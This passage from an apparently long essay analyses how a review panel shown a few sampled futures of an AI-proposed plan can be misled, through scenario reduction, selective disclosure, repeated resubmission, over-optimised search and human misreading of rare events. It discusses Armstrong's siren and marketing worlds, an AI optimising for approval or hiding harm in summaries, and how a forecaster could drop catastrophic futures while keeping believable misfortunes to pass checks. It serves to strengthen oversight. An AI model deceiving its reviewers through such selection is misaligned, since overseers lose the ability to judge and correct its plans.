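Well-meant selection is probably the most common kind. An engineer with thousands of simulated futures and a panel that can read only 20 will naturally pick 20 that seem to represent the rest. The engineer would be open about this method, but it can still leave out the catastrophic futures.

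### How a fair summary loses the famine

Stochastic programming is a branch of mathematics for finding the best decision under uncertainty, such as how many power stations to build before anyone knows future demand. Planners list possible scenarios with their probabilities, but the list is often too long for a computer to handle. Scenario reduction replaces it with a shorter one. *Towards the full information chain theory* (2013) gives the goal as keeping the best achievable result calculated from the short list as close as possible to the one calculated from the full list.

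A standard method comes from Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003). It measures how far apart the scenarios are, then looks for a short list that lies close to the original distribution. Each deleted scenario passes its probability to the nearest one that remains. If *p* is the original probability, the new probability of a kept scenario *j* is

*q*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ + Σ *p*ᵢ,

where the sum covers the deleted scenarios closest to *j*. As *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026) explains, the new probabilities follow immediately once someone has settled which scenarios to keep. Finding the ideal set is very slow for long lists, so planners use shortcuts. One shortcut repeatedly deletes whichever scenario is cheapest to lose, counting its probability and its distance from the others.

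Suppose the forecaster has drawn 100 futures and scored each by food per person in year 50, with today's level set to 100. The futures fall into five clusters, and the engineer wants to show one typical future from each of four of those clusters.

| Kind of future | Number out of 100 | Food per person | Distance to nearest other kind | Probability × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 30 | 130 | 15 | 4.50 |
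| Growth | 35 | 115 | 15 | 5.25 |
| Stagnation | 24 | 100 | 15 | 3.60 |
| Recession | 10 | 85 | 15 | 1.50 |
| Famine | 1 | 20 | 65 | 0.65 |

The forecaster drops the famine first because its removal counts as the smallest loss, and adds its 1% probability to the recession, which the panel sees as having a probability of 11%. Average food per person rises only from 112.0 to 112.6, so someone deciding how many grain silos to build might be little affected. But the panel now sees four futures without a famine, and their probabilities add up to 100%.

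Another shortcut starts with the most central future and adds others one at a time. In this example it would add the famine last.

The result depends on how the engineer measures distance. *Stochastic Decision-Making Model for Aggregation of Residential Units with PV-Systems and Storages* (2020) uses squared differences. Squaring increases the penalty for dropping extreme scenarios, so in this example the engineer would drop the recession first and keep the famine on a list of four, but not on a list of three. If the engineer measured deaths instead, and the famine killed 3 billion people while the recession killed 10 million, the famine would stay on any list of two or more.

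Researchers know that reduction can lose important information. *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods for power system* (2022) reports on work in which reduction saved a lot of computing time but had a relatively large effect on accuracy for some problems. *Stable optimisation-based scenario generation via game theoretic approach* (2023) mentions newer "problem-based" methods, which take account of the decision the scenarios are meant to inform. A preview could similarly keep any future that would change the verdict, but someone would still have to specify what would change it, and nobody can do that for a kind of harm they haven't thought of.

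### Treating silence as bad news

Economists have asked how much a reader can learn from someone who tells the truth selectively. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) develop the most optimistic answer, the unravelling argument, for sellers and buyers. In Milgrom's example, a salesman on commission knows several facts about his product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman withholds something, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters.

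Suppose the panel knows that the forecaster drew 100 futures and counted the catastrophes. The count is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the forecaster can publish it or stay silent.

1. If reviewers take silence to mean the average, 50, a forecaster with a count of 0 or 25 does better by publishing.
2. Silence now comes only from counts of 50, 75 and 100, which average 75. A forecaster with a count of 50 therefore publishes too.
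3. The remaining counts, 75 and 100, average 87.5, so a forecaster with 75 publishes.
4. Only a count of 100 is left, and reviewers can treat silence as an admission that every future was catastrophic.

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". This skepticism works only if the panel can verify what the forecaster publishes, knows that the forecaster wants approval, and is willing to reject a plan because the forecaster stayed silent. Publishing must also cost little. Most importantly, the panel must know that the missing evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

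The panel also has limited time to read. In a variation of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst he has heard. This assumption tells a panel shown 20 clean futures little, since "no better than clean" covers both prosperity and extinction. But a panel without time to read the other 80 futures should still demand the number of catastrophes among them and, like Milgrom's buyer, assume the worst if the forecaster refuses.

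### When nobody knows how many futures there were

The forecaster could reply that it drew only 20 futures, and an honest forecaster with little computing power would say the same. If the panel rejected every plan defended this way, it would reject the honest forecasters' plans too. If it accepts some, a forecaster that discarded 80 bad futures benefits from the honest forecasters' credibility. Milgrom suggested modelling a case where the buyer can't verify how many facts the seller has, but left that work to others.

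*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) describes the simplest model, in which the sender has either one piece of evidence or none, and the reader can't tell which. A sender with bad evidence keeps quiet and passes for one with none, so unravelling stops partway.

Gao extends this to large data sets, such as the trial results a company submits to a drug regulator. The regulator can confirm that the data are real more easily than that they are complete. In Gao's model, a sender with a lot of data and a poor product drops observations until the rest looks like data from a better product. Senders with a good product and little data disclose everything, but the reader's doubts still hurt them.

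If 20 perfect futures would look suspicious, a forecaster following this strategy would remove only the catastrophes and keep a few recessions and a border war, in the proportions that a safe plan would produce. The preview would then pass a test that compared how often ordinary misfortunes appeared in it with their known frequencies.

In Gao's model, the reader can see that a sender who drops data has submitted a smaller data set. A preview with exactly 20 places hides such omissions because the forecaster can replace every future it discards. Gao also finds that the outcome is closer to full disclosure when the reader is more certain how much data the sender has. Even a rough upper bound on the number of draws, perhaps from the forecaster's computing bill, would therefore help the panel.

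### When selection helps the reader

Selected evidence isn't always worse than random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a reader who sees *n* random draws with one who sees the best *n* of *k* draws, where *k* is larger than *n*. The second reader knows *k* and corrects for the selection. One of the paper's examples is the French *agrégation*, a teachers' exam in which candidates draw a couple of subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. An examiner who knows this rule can expect a better performance and mark accordingly.

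Selection helps or harms depending on how the noise in the scores is distributed. Suppose each future's score is the plan's underlying quality plus noise, and the panel sees only the best score. The table shows the typical error that remains after the panel subtracts the average boost from selection. In both cases, the noise in a single random draw has a standard deviation of 1.

| What the panel sees | Error with normal (bell-curve) noise | Error with exponential noise |
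|---|---|---|
| One random future | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The best of 10 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| The best of 100 | 0.43 | 1.28 |

Normal noise has a thin upper tail, so the best of 100 draws nearly always lands about the same distance above the true quality. That one selected future is then as informative as the average of about five random ones. An exponential distribution has a thicker upper tail, which spreads out the best draws and makes correcting for selection less reliable. The Gumbel distribution falls between the two. Taking the best of *k* draws from it shifts the score by log *k* and changes nothing else, so selection neither helps nor harms.

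Di Tillio and colleagues show that the reader may not need to observe *k*. If extra draws take the sender effort or money, and the reader knows how much, the reader can work out how many the sender would make. A reader can sometimes gain by refusing to look at more than one draw, because the sender then has more reason to collect a large pool to choose from, and the reader doesn't have to study that pool.

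This example assumes that a better plan raises the scores of all futures by the same amount, which is the important assumption for a panel worried about catastrophe. A plan with a 1% risk of famine may be identical to a safe plan in the other 99% of futures. The best 20 of 100 futures would then look the same for both plans, however well the panel corrected for selection.

The selection rule also matters. Di Tillio and colleagues find that, when noise is normally distributed, readers gain from seeing the highest draws but lose from truncation, where they see only draws above a fixed level. A forecaster truncates when it discards every future with a famine and draws a replacement. It can always produce 20 famine-free futures unless a famine is certain, so the reader learns nothing more about the risk from seeing them.

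### One true anecdote

A forecaster might share most of the panel's aims and still lean slightly towards approval. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies this milder conflict. A sender has *n* true anecdotes about some state of the world and passes exactly one to a reader, who then acts. Both want the action to fit the truth, but the sender prefers a slightly higher action than the reader does. The reader knows *n* and the size of the disagreement.

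The reader expects a bias and subtracts it. The sender then gains by choosing a slightly more extreme anecdote, the reader subtracts more, and so on. To see where this stops, suppose the sender aims at a target *r* above its best estimate of the truth and sends the nearest anecdote. Anecdotes become scarcer further out, so the one it sends exceeds the truth by a smaller amount, δ, on average. In equilibrium,

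*r* − δ = the disagreement between sender and reader.

A sender with thousands of anecdotes has one close to almost any moderate target, so the gap between *r* and δ is tiny. The gap matches even a small disagreement only when the target is far into the tail. A well-informed sender with a slight bias therefore sends nearly the most extreme anecdote it has, although it almost certainly has another that would reveal the truth.

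The reader's correction is right on average, so the sender fails to mislead anyone. But the reader's estimate becomes less precise, by an amount that again depends on the tails. With normal noise, a sufficiently well-informed sender is worth listening to however biased it is. With fatter-tailed Laplace noise, Haghtalab and colleagues show that the reader may prefer a less informed sender that shares the reader's aims. Their formulas imply a typical error of 1.28 for an extremely biased sender with unlimited anecdotes, and 0.71 for a like-minded sender that knows the truth but has only two anecdotes to choose from. By that measure, a small forecaster that shares the panel's aims could be more useful than a powerful one that doesn't.

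If senders can commit to a rule beforehand, the conflict disappears. The reader will correct for any bias anyway, so the sender does best by committing to send the most informative anecdote. For common distributions and a large enough *n*, this is the most representative anecdote, meaning the one closest to the sender's best estimate of the truth.

That is a good rule for conveying a single quantity, such as how fast the economy will grow. Using it for a preview would repeat the engineer's mistake, because the 20 futures closest to the average would include no famine. A panel looking for tail outcomes needs the forecaster to promise something different, such as choosing the futures at random.

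### How far to discount a clean preview

The same 20 clean futures can be strong evidence that a plan is safe or no evidence at all, depending on how they were chosen. Suppose the reviewers initially think a plan is equally likely to be entirely safe or to carry a particular risk of catastrophe. The last three columns show how confident they should be, after a clean preview, that the plan is entirely safe, for three sizes of that risk.

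| How the forecaster chose the 20 | Risks ruled out with 95% confidence | Safe or 1% risk? | Safe or 10% risk? | Safe or 80% risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | above 13.9% | 55% | 89% | almost 100% |
| The best 20 of 100 | above 86% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| The best 20 of an unlimited number | none below 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% chance of random, 10% chance of unlimited selection | none below 100% | 54% | 83% | 91% |

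When the panel knows that it is seeing the best 20 of 100 futures, it learns almost nothing about any risk below about 60% from four weeks of reading. But if even one of the 20 ended in catastrophe, the forecaster couldn't find 20 clean futures, so at least 81 of the 100 ended in catastrophe. If the forecaster had instead shown the worst 20, a clean set would prove that all 100 were clean, and the panel could rule out risks above 3%.

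If the forecaster can draw any number of futures and choose which to show, reading them should not change reviewers' confidence. Even if reviewers believe the forecaster probably drew at random, as in the last row, a 10% chance of unlimited selection caps their confidence at 91%, however many clean futures they read. A 10% chance that the forecast distribution omits the catastrophe sets the same cap.

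That row also assumes that forecasters select equally often for safe and dangerous plans. A forecaster with a safe plan has little reason to select, since its random draws are already clean. If forecasters selected for half of the dangerous plans, the cap would fall to 67%.

Reviewers should therefore ask how many futures the forecaster drew, and how it chose these 20, before they start to read. If only the forecaster can answer and nobody can check what it says, their situation is at best the one in the last row. The first row applies only if they know that the forecaster committed to a fixed set of random draws before seeing any of them.

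## When plans are revised until the preview looks good

If a plan fails its review, its designers will probably change something and submit it again. Even if every preview is a random sample of all the plan's possible futures, the plan that eventually passes may still be dangerous, because its designers kept revising until one preview looked good.

### Submitting the plan again

If a plan has a 10% risk of catastrophe, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 sampled futures will contain one. If its designers submit the plan ten times, with 20 new samples each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰, or 73%. With a limit of three tries, as Yudkowsky suggested for the Last Judge, the chance is still 32%.

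A panel that kept the earlier results wouldn't make this mistake, because ten previews contain 200 futures, and about 20 of those would end in catastrophe. But the designers could slightly change a grain subsidy and call the result a new plan, and the old previews would no longer strictly apply to it.

The panel can allow for this by enlarging every preview from the start. To keep the overall chance of passing a 10% risk below 5%, it needs 29 futures per preview if it allows one attempt, 51 if it allows ten, and 72 if it allows a hundred. The panel can therefore guard against resubmission with fairly few extra futures per preview, provided that it limits the number of attempts beforehand and draws new futures each time.

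### Repairing only the disasters that turned up

Designers may prefer to reuse the old futures. The forecaster can replay the same droughts, elections and epidemics under the revised plan. This is a sensible way to check whether a repair works, but it is poor evidence that the plan is safe.

In the earlier example, a plan has 100 rare ways to fail, which together affect about 9.5% of futures. In the first preview of 20 futures, one has a famine caused by a wheat disease and another has a burst dam. The designers switch to a resistant wheat and strengthen the dam. When the forecaster replays the same 20 futures, none has a failure. But 98 of the 100 possible failures remain, and the true risk has fallen only from 9.5% to 9.3%. A new set of 20 futures would be free of failures only 14% of the time.

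If both disasters had come from the same fault, fixing it could have removed most of the risk. Revision is worth doing, but the panel needs to sample new futures to find out how much it helped.

### The optimizer's curse

Designers can also prepare several plans and submit the one with the best results. Suppose they test 30 plans on 20 futures each, and every plan has a 10% risk of catastrophe. There is a 98% chance that at least one plan will show no catastrophes, giving it an estimated risk of zero despite its true risk of 10%.

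*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem with estimating the value of several options and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest is likely to have a favourable error, so the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated. If three options are all truly worth 0, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 options it is about 2, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

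The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is often chosen on merit. It is still larger than Smith and Winkler first reported, because an error in their simulation made several figures too low. Their 2007 correction raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, even though people choose the best option 73% of the time.

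So choosing the plan with the highest estimate can be reasonable, even though believing that estimate is a mistake. This matters to a panel because it has to decide whether a plan is safe enough, and even the safest of 30 plans may not be.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the simplest case, the correction multiplies the estimate's distance from that value by *V*/(*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of the options' true values and *E* is the variance of the errors. If *V* and *E* are equal, an estimate 2 points above the expected value becomes 1 point above it.

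Statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a paper of his, published a year after theirs, also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can use the results for all the options to estimate how much they really differ. Across the 30 plans, the designers would see about 60 catastrophes in 600 futures, with no more variation between plans than chance would produce. The analysis would raise the clean plan's estimated risk from zero to nearly 10%. A panel can run this analysis only if the designers also hand over the results for the 29 plans they rejected.

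### How many futures an adjustable plan needs

Most plans have settings that designers can adjust continuously, such as the size of the grain reserve or the share of farmland under irrigation. A computer could search for the cheapest combination of settings that avoids catastrophe in all *N* sampled futures. Engineers call this the scenario approach. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the number of samples that is enough for the result to hold up in futures the computer didn't use:

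*N* ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*).

Here *d* is the number of adjustable settings, ε is the highest risk the designers will accept, and β is the allowed chance that the true risk exceeds ε because the sample was unrepresentative. With ε at 1% and β at one in a million, a plan with 10 settings needs about 4,800 futures, and one with 1,000 settings needs about 203,000. Making β ten thousand times smaller adds only about 1,800 futures.

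The formula simplifies an exact condition,

Σ C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1,

which needs only about 3,300 and 116,000 futures in the same two cases. With one setting, it becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the formula for missing a catastrophe in *N* random futures. The nuclear engineers' rule is an example, because setting a temperature limit at the highest of 59 simulated results means adjusting one number to fit 59 scenarios.

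The exact condition also applies to small previews. The table uses 95% confidence and assumes the designers adjusted the plan until every sampled future was clean.

| Adjustable settings | Risks that 20 futures rule out | Futures needed to rule out risks above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 13.9% | 299 |
| 2 | above 21.6% | 473 |
| 5 | above 40.1% | 913 |
| 10 | above 65.3% | 1,568 |
| 20 | above 99.7% | about 2,800 |

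If designers adjust a plan's 20 settings until nothing goes wrong in 20 sampled futures, that result is almost no evidence that the plan will work in other futures, because they could have used one setting to fix each sampled future.

The number of settings, *d*, matters because in a convex problem at most *d* of the sampled futures determine the solution. (Roughly, a problem is convex if any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, and if a plan that no small change can improve is the best available.) If the only setting is the size of the grain reserve, the worst sampled drought determines it. Deleting all the other futures would leave the answer unchanged, so they work much like a fresh test of it.

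Campi and his co-authors try the method on a device that cancels noise in a system whose properties are only roughly known. They have three numbers to choose, the device's two settings and the limit on output variance, so with ε at 1% and β at one in ten billion they need 5,206 sampled systems. The resulting device keeps the output variance below 1.16 in at least 99% of possible systems. A device tuned only for the expected system does better on that system but exceeds the limit on some others.

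*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the simple formula to controllers that plan ahead. Each scenario can be a series of disturbances over the planning period, which is a small version of a sampled future. The controller's designers can write the limits it must stay within as equations, but a panel would first need a computer test that recognises every kind of catastrophe. The result also covers only the forecast distribution.

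A plan can also change which futures are likely. For example, a new crop may change where people live and which diseases spread. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions with this kind of effect. One of its guarantees covers a new decision only under the conditions that the current decision creates. Designers who revised a food plan using futures generated under an earlier version would therefore have to generate new futures under the revised plan.

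### When the problem isn't convex

Planning the world's food supply is very unlikely to be a convex problem. For example, a large dam at either of two sites might prevent a water shortage, but half a dam at each would not.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, explain what this costs. More than *d* futures may now determine the solution, so nobody can work out a sufficient sample size from *d* beforehand. Designers have to find a plan first and then count the futures that determined it. One way is to delete the futures one at a time and rerun the search, restoring a future only if the plan changes without it. If *k* of the *N* futures remain at the end, a simple version of the guarantee says that, with confidence 1 − β, the risk is no higher than

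ε(*k*) = 1 − [β / (*N* × C(*N*, *k*))]^(1/(*N* − *k*)).

With 1,000 futures and β at one in a million, the limit is 5.4% if 6 futures determined the plan, 7.7% if 11 did, and about 32% if 100 did. If all 1,000 did, there is no guarantee. With 20 futures and 95% confidence, the limit is about 65% if 5 futures determined the plan, compared with 40% for a convex plan with 5 settings.

This theory covers any fixed procedure whose result is acceptable in every sampled future, so in principle it could cover an AI system that keeps redesigning a plan. But applying it would require rerunning the whole design process many times. A committee that spent two years negotiating a plan can't repeat its negotiations as if it had never seen one of the sampled futures.

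The panel can avoid the calculation by testing the finished plan on fresh futures and using the ordinary formula for a fixed plan. This test can show whether the designers fitted the plan too closely to particular droughts and epidemics, but not whether they fitted it too closely to the reviewers' questions, because the reviewers will ask the same questions about the new futures.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

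In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) argues that a search for futures people approve of can find terrible ones, even if people see exactly the future they will get. He begins with a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil.

1. The AI designs possible futures and shows them to people, together with a way to bring each one about. If people approve a future, it happens exactly as shown.
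2. The AI has to be honest at every step. It can do harm only through its choice of which futures to present.
3. People judge a future by their inspection criteria, which include their values, the measures they use and the ways they follow up on a suspicion. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future.
4. The AI can therefore design a future that satisfies the criteria while putting as much suffering as possible where nobody will look. Armstrong calls the result a siren world.
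5. Such futures are possible whether or not an evil AI designs them. A thorough enough search for futures that pass inspection will eventually come across some.

Armstrong accepts that siren worlds may be rarer than good futures that look equally attractive, since hiding the suffering takes extra machinery. He also worries about marketing worlds, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but are optimised to seem good. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the best score on some measure of how good their worlds look. One has a population of independent, happy people. The other has lifelike puppets and can make them do whatever raises the score. The second will probably win, because happy people have no reason to keep showing an observer that they are happy.

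An ordinary search for a good food plan could go wrong in the same way. Draining underground water may produce more food than conserving it throughout the 50-year preview, then cause a famine in year 70. If designers rank thousands of plans by how good their previews look, the top plans will tend to be those that move harm past year 50, into very rare events, or onto groups too small to appear among the 50 lives. This can happen even if nobody intends it and every preview is random and accurate.

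Adding more checks doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong says that if a search filters first by a summary, then by an automated check and finally by a brief human inspection, it will favour whatever passes all three.

### Searching less thoroughly

Armstrong's main remedy is to search less hard. He first suggests satisficing, which means accepting anything good enough instead of looking for the best. People would define an acceptable future as one they would call pretty cool, then choose at random among the acceptable ones. Siren worlds would rank at the top of a full search, but ordinary acceptable futures would greatly outnumber them, so a random choice would be unlikely to pick one.

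Armstrong also considers choosing the best of 1,000 random futures. A sample that small probably wouldn't include a siren world, but he doubts that it would include a good future either, and guesses that people might have to search a trillion futures to find one. A more realistic set could come from 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter to humanity, which give 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. He thinks this set would be much more likely to include an acceptable future than the same number drawn at random. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable future, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than choosing the best of 1,000.

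Invented numbers can illustrate the advantage of a short search. Suppose the values of ordinary futures vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and reviewers rank these futures correctly. One future in 10,000 is a siren world, which is worth −1,000 but which reviewers always rank first.

| Futures searched | Chance of choosing a siren world | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −0.1 |
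| 6 | 0.06% | +0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | −7.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −631 |

Searching six futures works best here. If siren worlds didn't exist, searching more futures would always help, so the right limit on the search depends on how common siren worlds are, which nobody knows.

Accepting the first good-enough plan doesn't remove the statistical problem either. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) points out that people overvalue an uncertain option whenever they choose it because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. If every plan is truly worth 0, estimates have a standard error of 1, and people accept any plan with an estimate above 1, the estimates for accepted plans will average about 1.5.

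Other commenters on Armstrong's essay questioned whether siren worlds would be rare. One argued that builders are more likely to produce an AI with slightly wrong values than one with exactly the right values. If the resulting futures look good on inspection, bad futures may be common among those that pass, and choosing at random won't avoid them.

Another commenter criticized the list of 25 decisions. One decision might be whether to buy shares in a small AI company that later builds a system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. That system would benefit from approval, so it might fill its future with messages meant to persuade its inspectors. Armstrong had said that his list works only if none of the candidate AIs is trying to pass the inspection. The example shows how hard it would be to ensure this, since even an ordinary investment could lead to such an AI.

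A third commenter thought marketing worlds implausible because good things tend to come together. A car optimised for speed and efficiency will also be aerodynamic, and a society with good education and little poverty will probably also have less crime. Armstrong replied that this holds for ordinary improvements but can fail at the extreme. Many societies with few abortions are good in other ways too, but the society with the fewest possible abortions might have no pregnancies or no people.

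I find the commenter's argument persuasive for modest changes and Armstrong's for very thorough searches.

 A fifty-year plan that a powerful AI has chosen from millions of candidates is closer to the second case.

Years later, Armstrong largely agreed that careful modelling of uncertainty and preferences could solve the problem, though he thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful. He also noted that a short search gives no protection when an AI simulates the results of its choice and people glance at them before approving. If the AI is optimising for approval, it has already done the searching, and its single proposal may be a siren world.

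### Plans chosen for how their summaries read

Reviewers of a large plan mostly read summaries, so a search for plans they will approve can favour those that summarise well. Armstrong discussed this in an earlier essay, *Tools versus agents*, a response to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had distinguished agents from tools: both work out the best action, but an agent carries it out, while a tool describes it in a user-friendly way. Asked to prevent human suffering, both might consider two options, killing everyone or curing all diseases. The agent might kill everyone, while the tool would list both options and let people choose to cure diseases.

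Armstrong objects that a real plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, with no "kill all humans" label. People would depend on the AI's summary to learn where those steps led. If the AI counts a summary as good when people in the future would agree with it, a plan to kill everyone and describe this as curing everyone could score highly, depending on how the AI defines agreement. A plan to alter people's minds until they agree would also score highly. The rule for judging summaries therefore matters as much as the goal would in an AI that acts on its own.

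People can't easily train the AI to write better summaries of such plans, because they can't compare a summary with a plan they don't understand. They could train it on small problems, but Armstrong sees no guarantee that its accuracy would carry over to plans for the whole world. He thinks spot-checks are the best safeguard available, though a weak one.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, explains why simply asking for clear explanations may not work. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Designers might therefore require the AI to choose plans that people can understand, but they would have to state exactly what it should optimise:

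- If the AI optimises only for how accurately people understand its predictions, it may choose a prediction that comes true because people hear it. In an example that Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life. The disease is gone, at no cost.
- If it optimises only for a good result, it may tell people something false that leads them to act as it wants.
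- If it optimises for how happy people are, it may persuade them to take drugs.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any one of these failures is certain. He also says he has made little progress in describing precisely what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestion.

Commenters on Armstrong's essay made two points in favour of tools. An AI that takes human reactions into account has less reason to propose killing everyone, because people would refuse. A tool could also score each plan by what would happen if people carried it out, not by how they would react to reading about it, so a plan would not score higher for sounding good.

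Designers of an outcome preview could follow the second suggestion by keeping predicted approval out of the search. The AI would choose a plan by its forecast results, a separate system would summarise the plan by rules fixed beforehand, and the panel would see it only after the search ended. The designers would still learn something from each rejection about what the panel dislikes. After enough rejections, they would again be choosing plans because the panel would probably approve them, which is another reason to limit the number of attempts.

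## How reviewers read a handful of futures

Even if nobody has selected the futures or tuned the plan to please the panel, reviewers have to turn 20 stories into a judgement about risk. Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning about a risk. In a decision from description, someone reads the odds, like a parent who looks up a vaccine and learns that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. In a decision from experience, someone sees individual cases, like a doctor who has vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. Reviewers who read sampled futures without percentages are deciding from experience, as the doctor does.

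### Learning the odds by drawing

The vaccine example comes from *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), in which Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether the difference affects people's choices. They gave 100 students in Haifa several choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew a random outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

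| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the students who drew outcomes chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. The first row is closest to a panel's decision if rejecting a plan means a modest certain loss and approving it means a small chance of a large loss. In that row, twice as many students accepted the risk after drawing outcomes as after reading the odds.

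Students typically drew about seven times from each gamble, and many never saw the large loss. In the first row, 12 of the 25 who learned by drawing saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw the loss at least as often as expected, only 6 took the gamble.

Larger samples have the same problem. Hertwig and colleagues calculate what would happen if 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw. The event would come up twice, the expected number, for 285 people, more often for 323, and once or not at all for 392. The same figures apply to 1,000 panels that each read 20 futures of a plan with a 10% risk of catastrophe.

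### What remains when the sample is accurate

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection from Fox and Hadar, who suggested that sampling error explains the whole difference between decisions based on samples and decisions based on stated odds. If so, reviewers who read enough futures would decide just as they would after reading the odds.

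*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices differed between the two ways of learning by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of this difference. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome 36% of the time.

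But they weren't the only cause. Some experimenters had reduced or removed sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws or by making the drawn frequencies match the true odds. The gap in those experiments still averaged 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. (This average isn't directly comparable with the overall averages because the gap varies with the kind of choice, and is about 20 points when one option is certain.) Some of these methods also changed the task in other ways, so Wulff and colleagues looked for ordinary trials in which a person's sample happened to come within 10% of the true odds. They found 3,681 such trials, and the gap persisted in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately.

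It isn't clear why. One possible reason is recency: people may give more weight to the latest draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event. Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when people chose when to stop drawing, so it may not affect a panel given a fixed set of 20 futures. Another possible reason is that people give too little weight to rare outcomes even when they have seen them. But 12 of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected found underweighting and 14 found overweighting.

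Applying this remaining gap to a panel is therefore extrapolation. In the Haifa experiment, the largest possible loss was 64 cents, no outcome was rarer than 2.5%, and each student decided alone. Panel members would have four weeks, face much higher stakes and be able to talk to each other. They might well decide differently after reading futures than after reading odds, but nobody knows by how much.

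### One famine among twenty futures

Reviewers can also overestimate a rare risk. Suppose 1,000 panels each read 20 random futures of a plan with a 1% risk of famine. About 818 panels will see no famine, 165 will see one, and 17 will see two or more. If they estimate the risk by counting, these groups will put it at zero, 5%, and at least 10%, respectively. The panels that see one famine will therefore overestimate the risk fivefold. If the true risk were 0.1%, a panel that saw one famine would overestimate it fiftyfold.

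If one of 20 randomly sampled futures contains a famine, the 95% confidence interval for the risk of famine runs from about 0.13% to 25%. The observed rate of 5% is therefore a very rough estimate, and reviewers can't use it at all if someone deliberately included the famine in the sample.

People may also guess higher than the count suggests. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed people an animated series of random draws and asked how often a quantity would exceed a marked level. When the correct answer was 5% (or 95%, in a mirror-image version), the average error was 14 points. Nobody can underestimate a 5% chance by more than 5 points, so most of the error must have come from people who greatly overestimated it. For an outcome that practically never happened, the average error was still 6 points. A few people misunderstanding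 the question could explain much of that, and people who saw static charts did no better.

A single forecast can also attract too much attention. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, studied maps that show many possible tracks for one hurricane. Viewers generally understood from the spread of the tracks where the storm was likely to go, but when they judged the danger at one point, they sometimes seemed to give too much weight to individual tracks. Similarly, a reviewer worried about one region might give too much weight to the one future in which it starves.

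A famine told through 50 life stories would probably affect reviewers more than a line on a map. They might respond to how terrible the famine is and hardly consider how likely it is, a mistake known as probability neglect. This is conjecture, since these experiments tested bars and storm tracks rather than outcome previews.

Adding a percentage may not stop reviewers from overreacting. According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles, people who read the odds tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. But a panel that sees both the famine and its probability at least has the information to correct for this.

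### Better ways to show the samples

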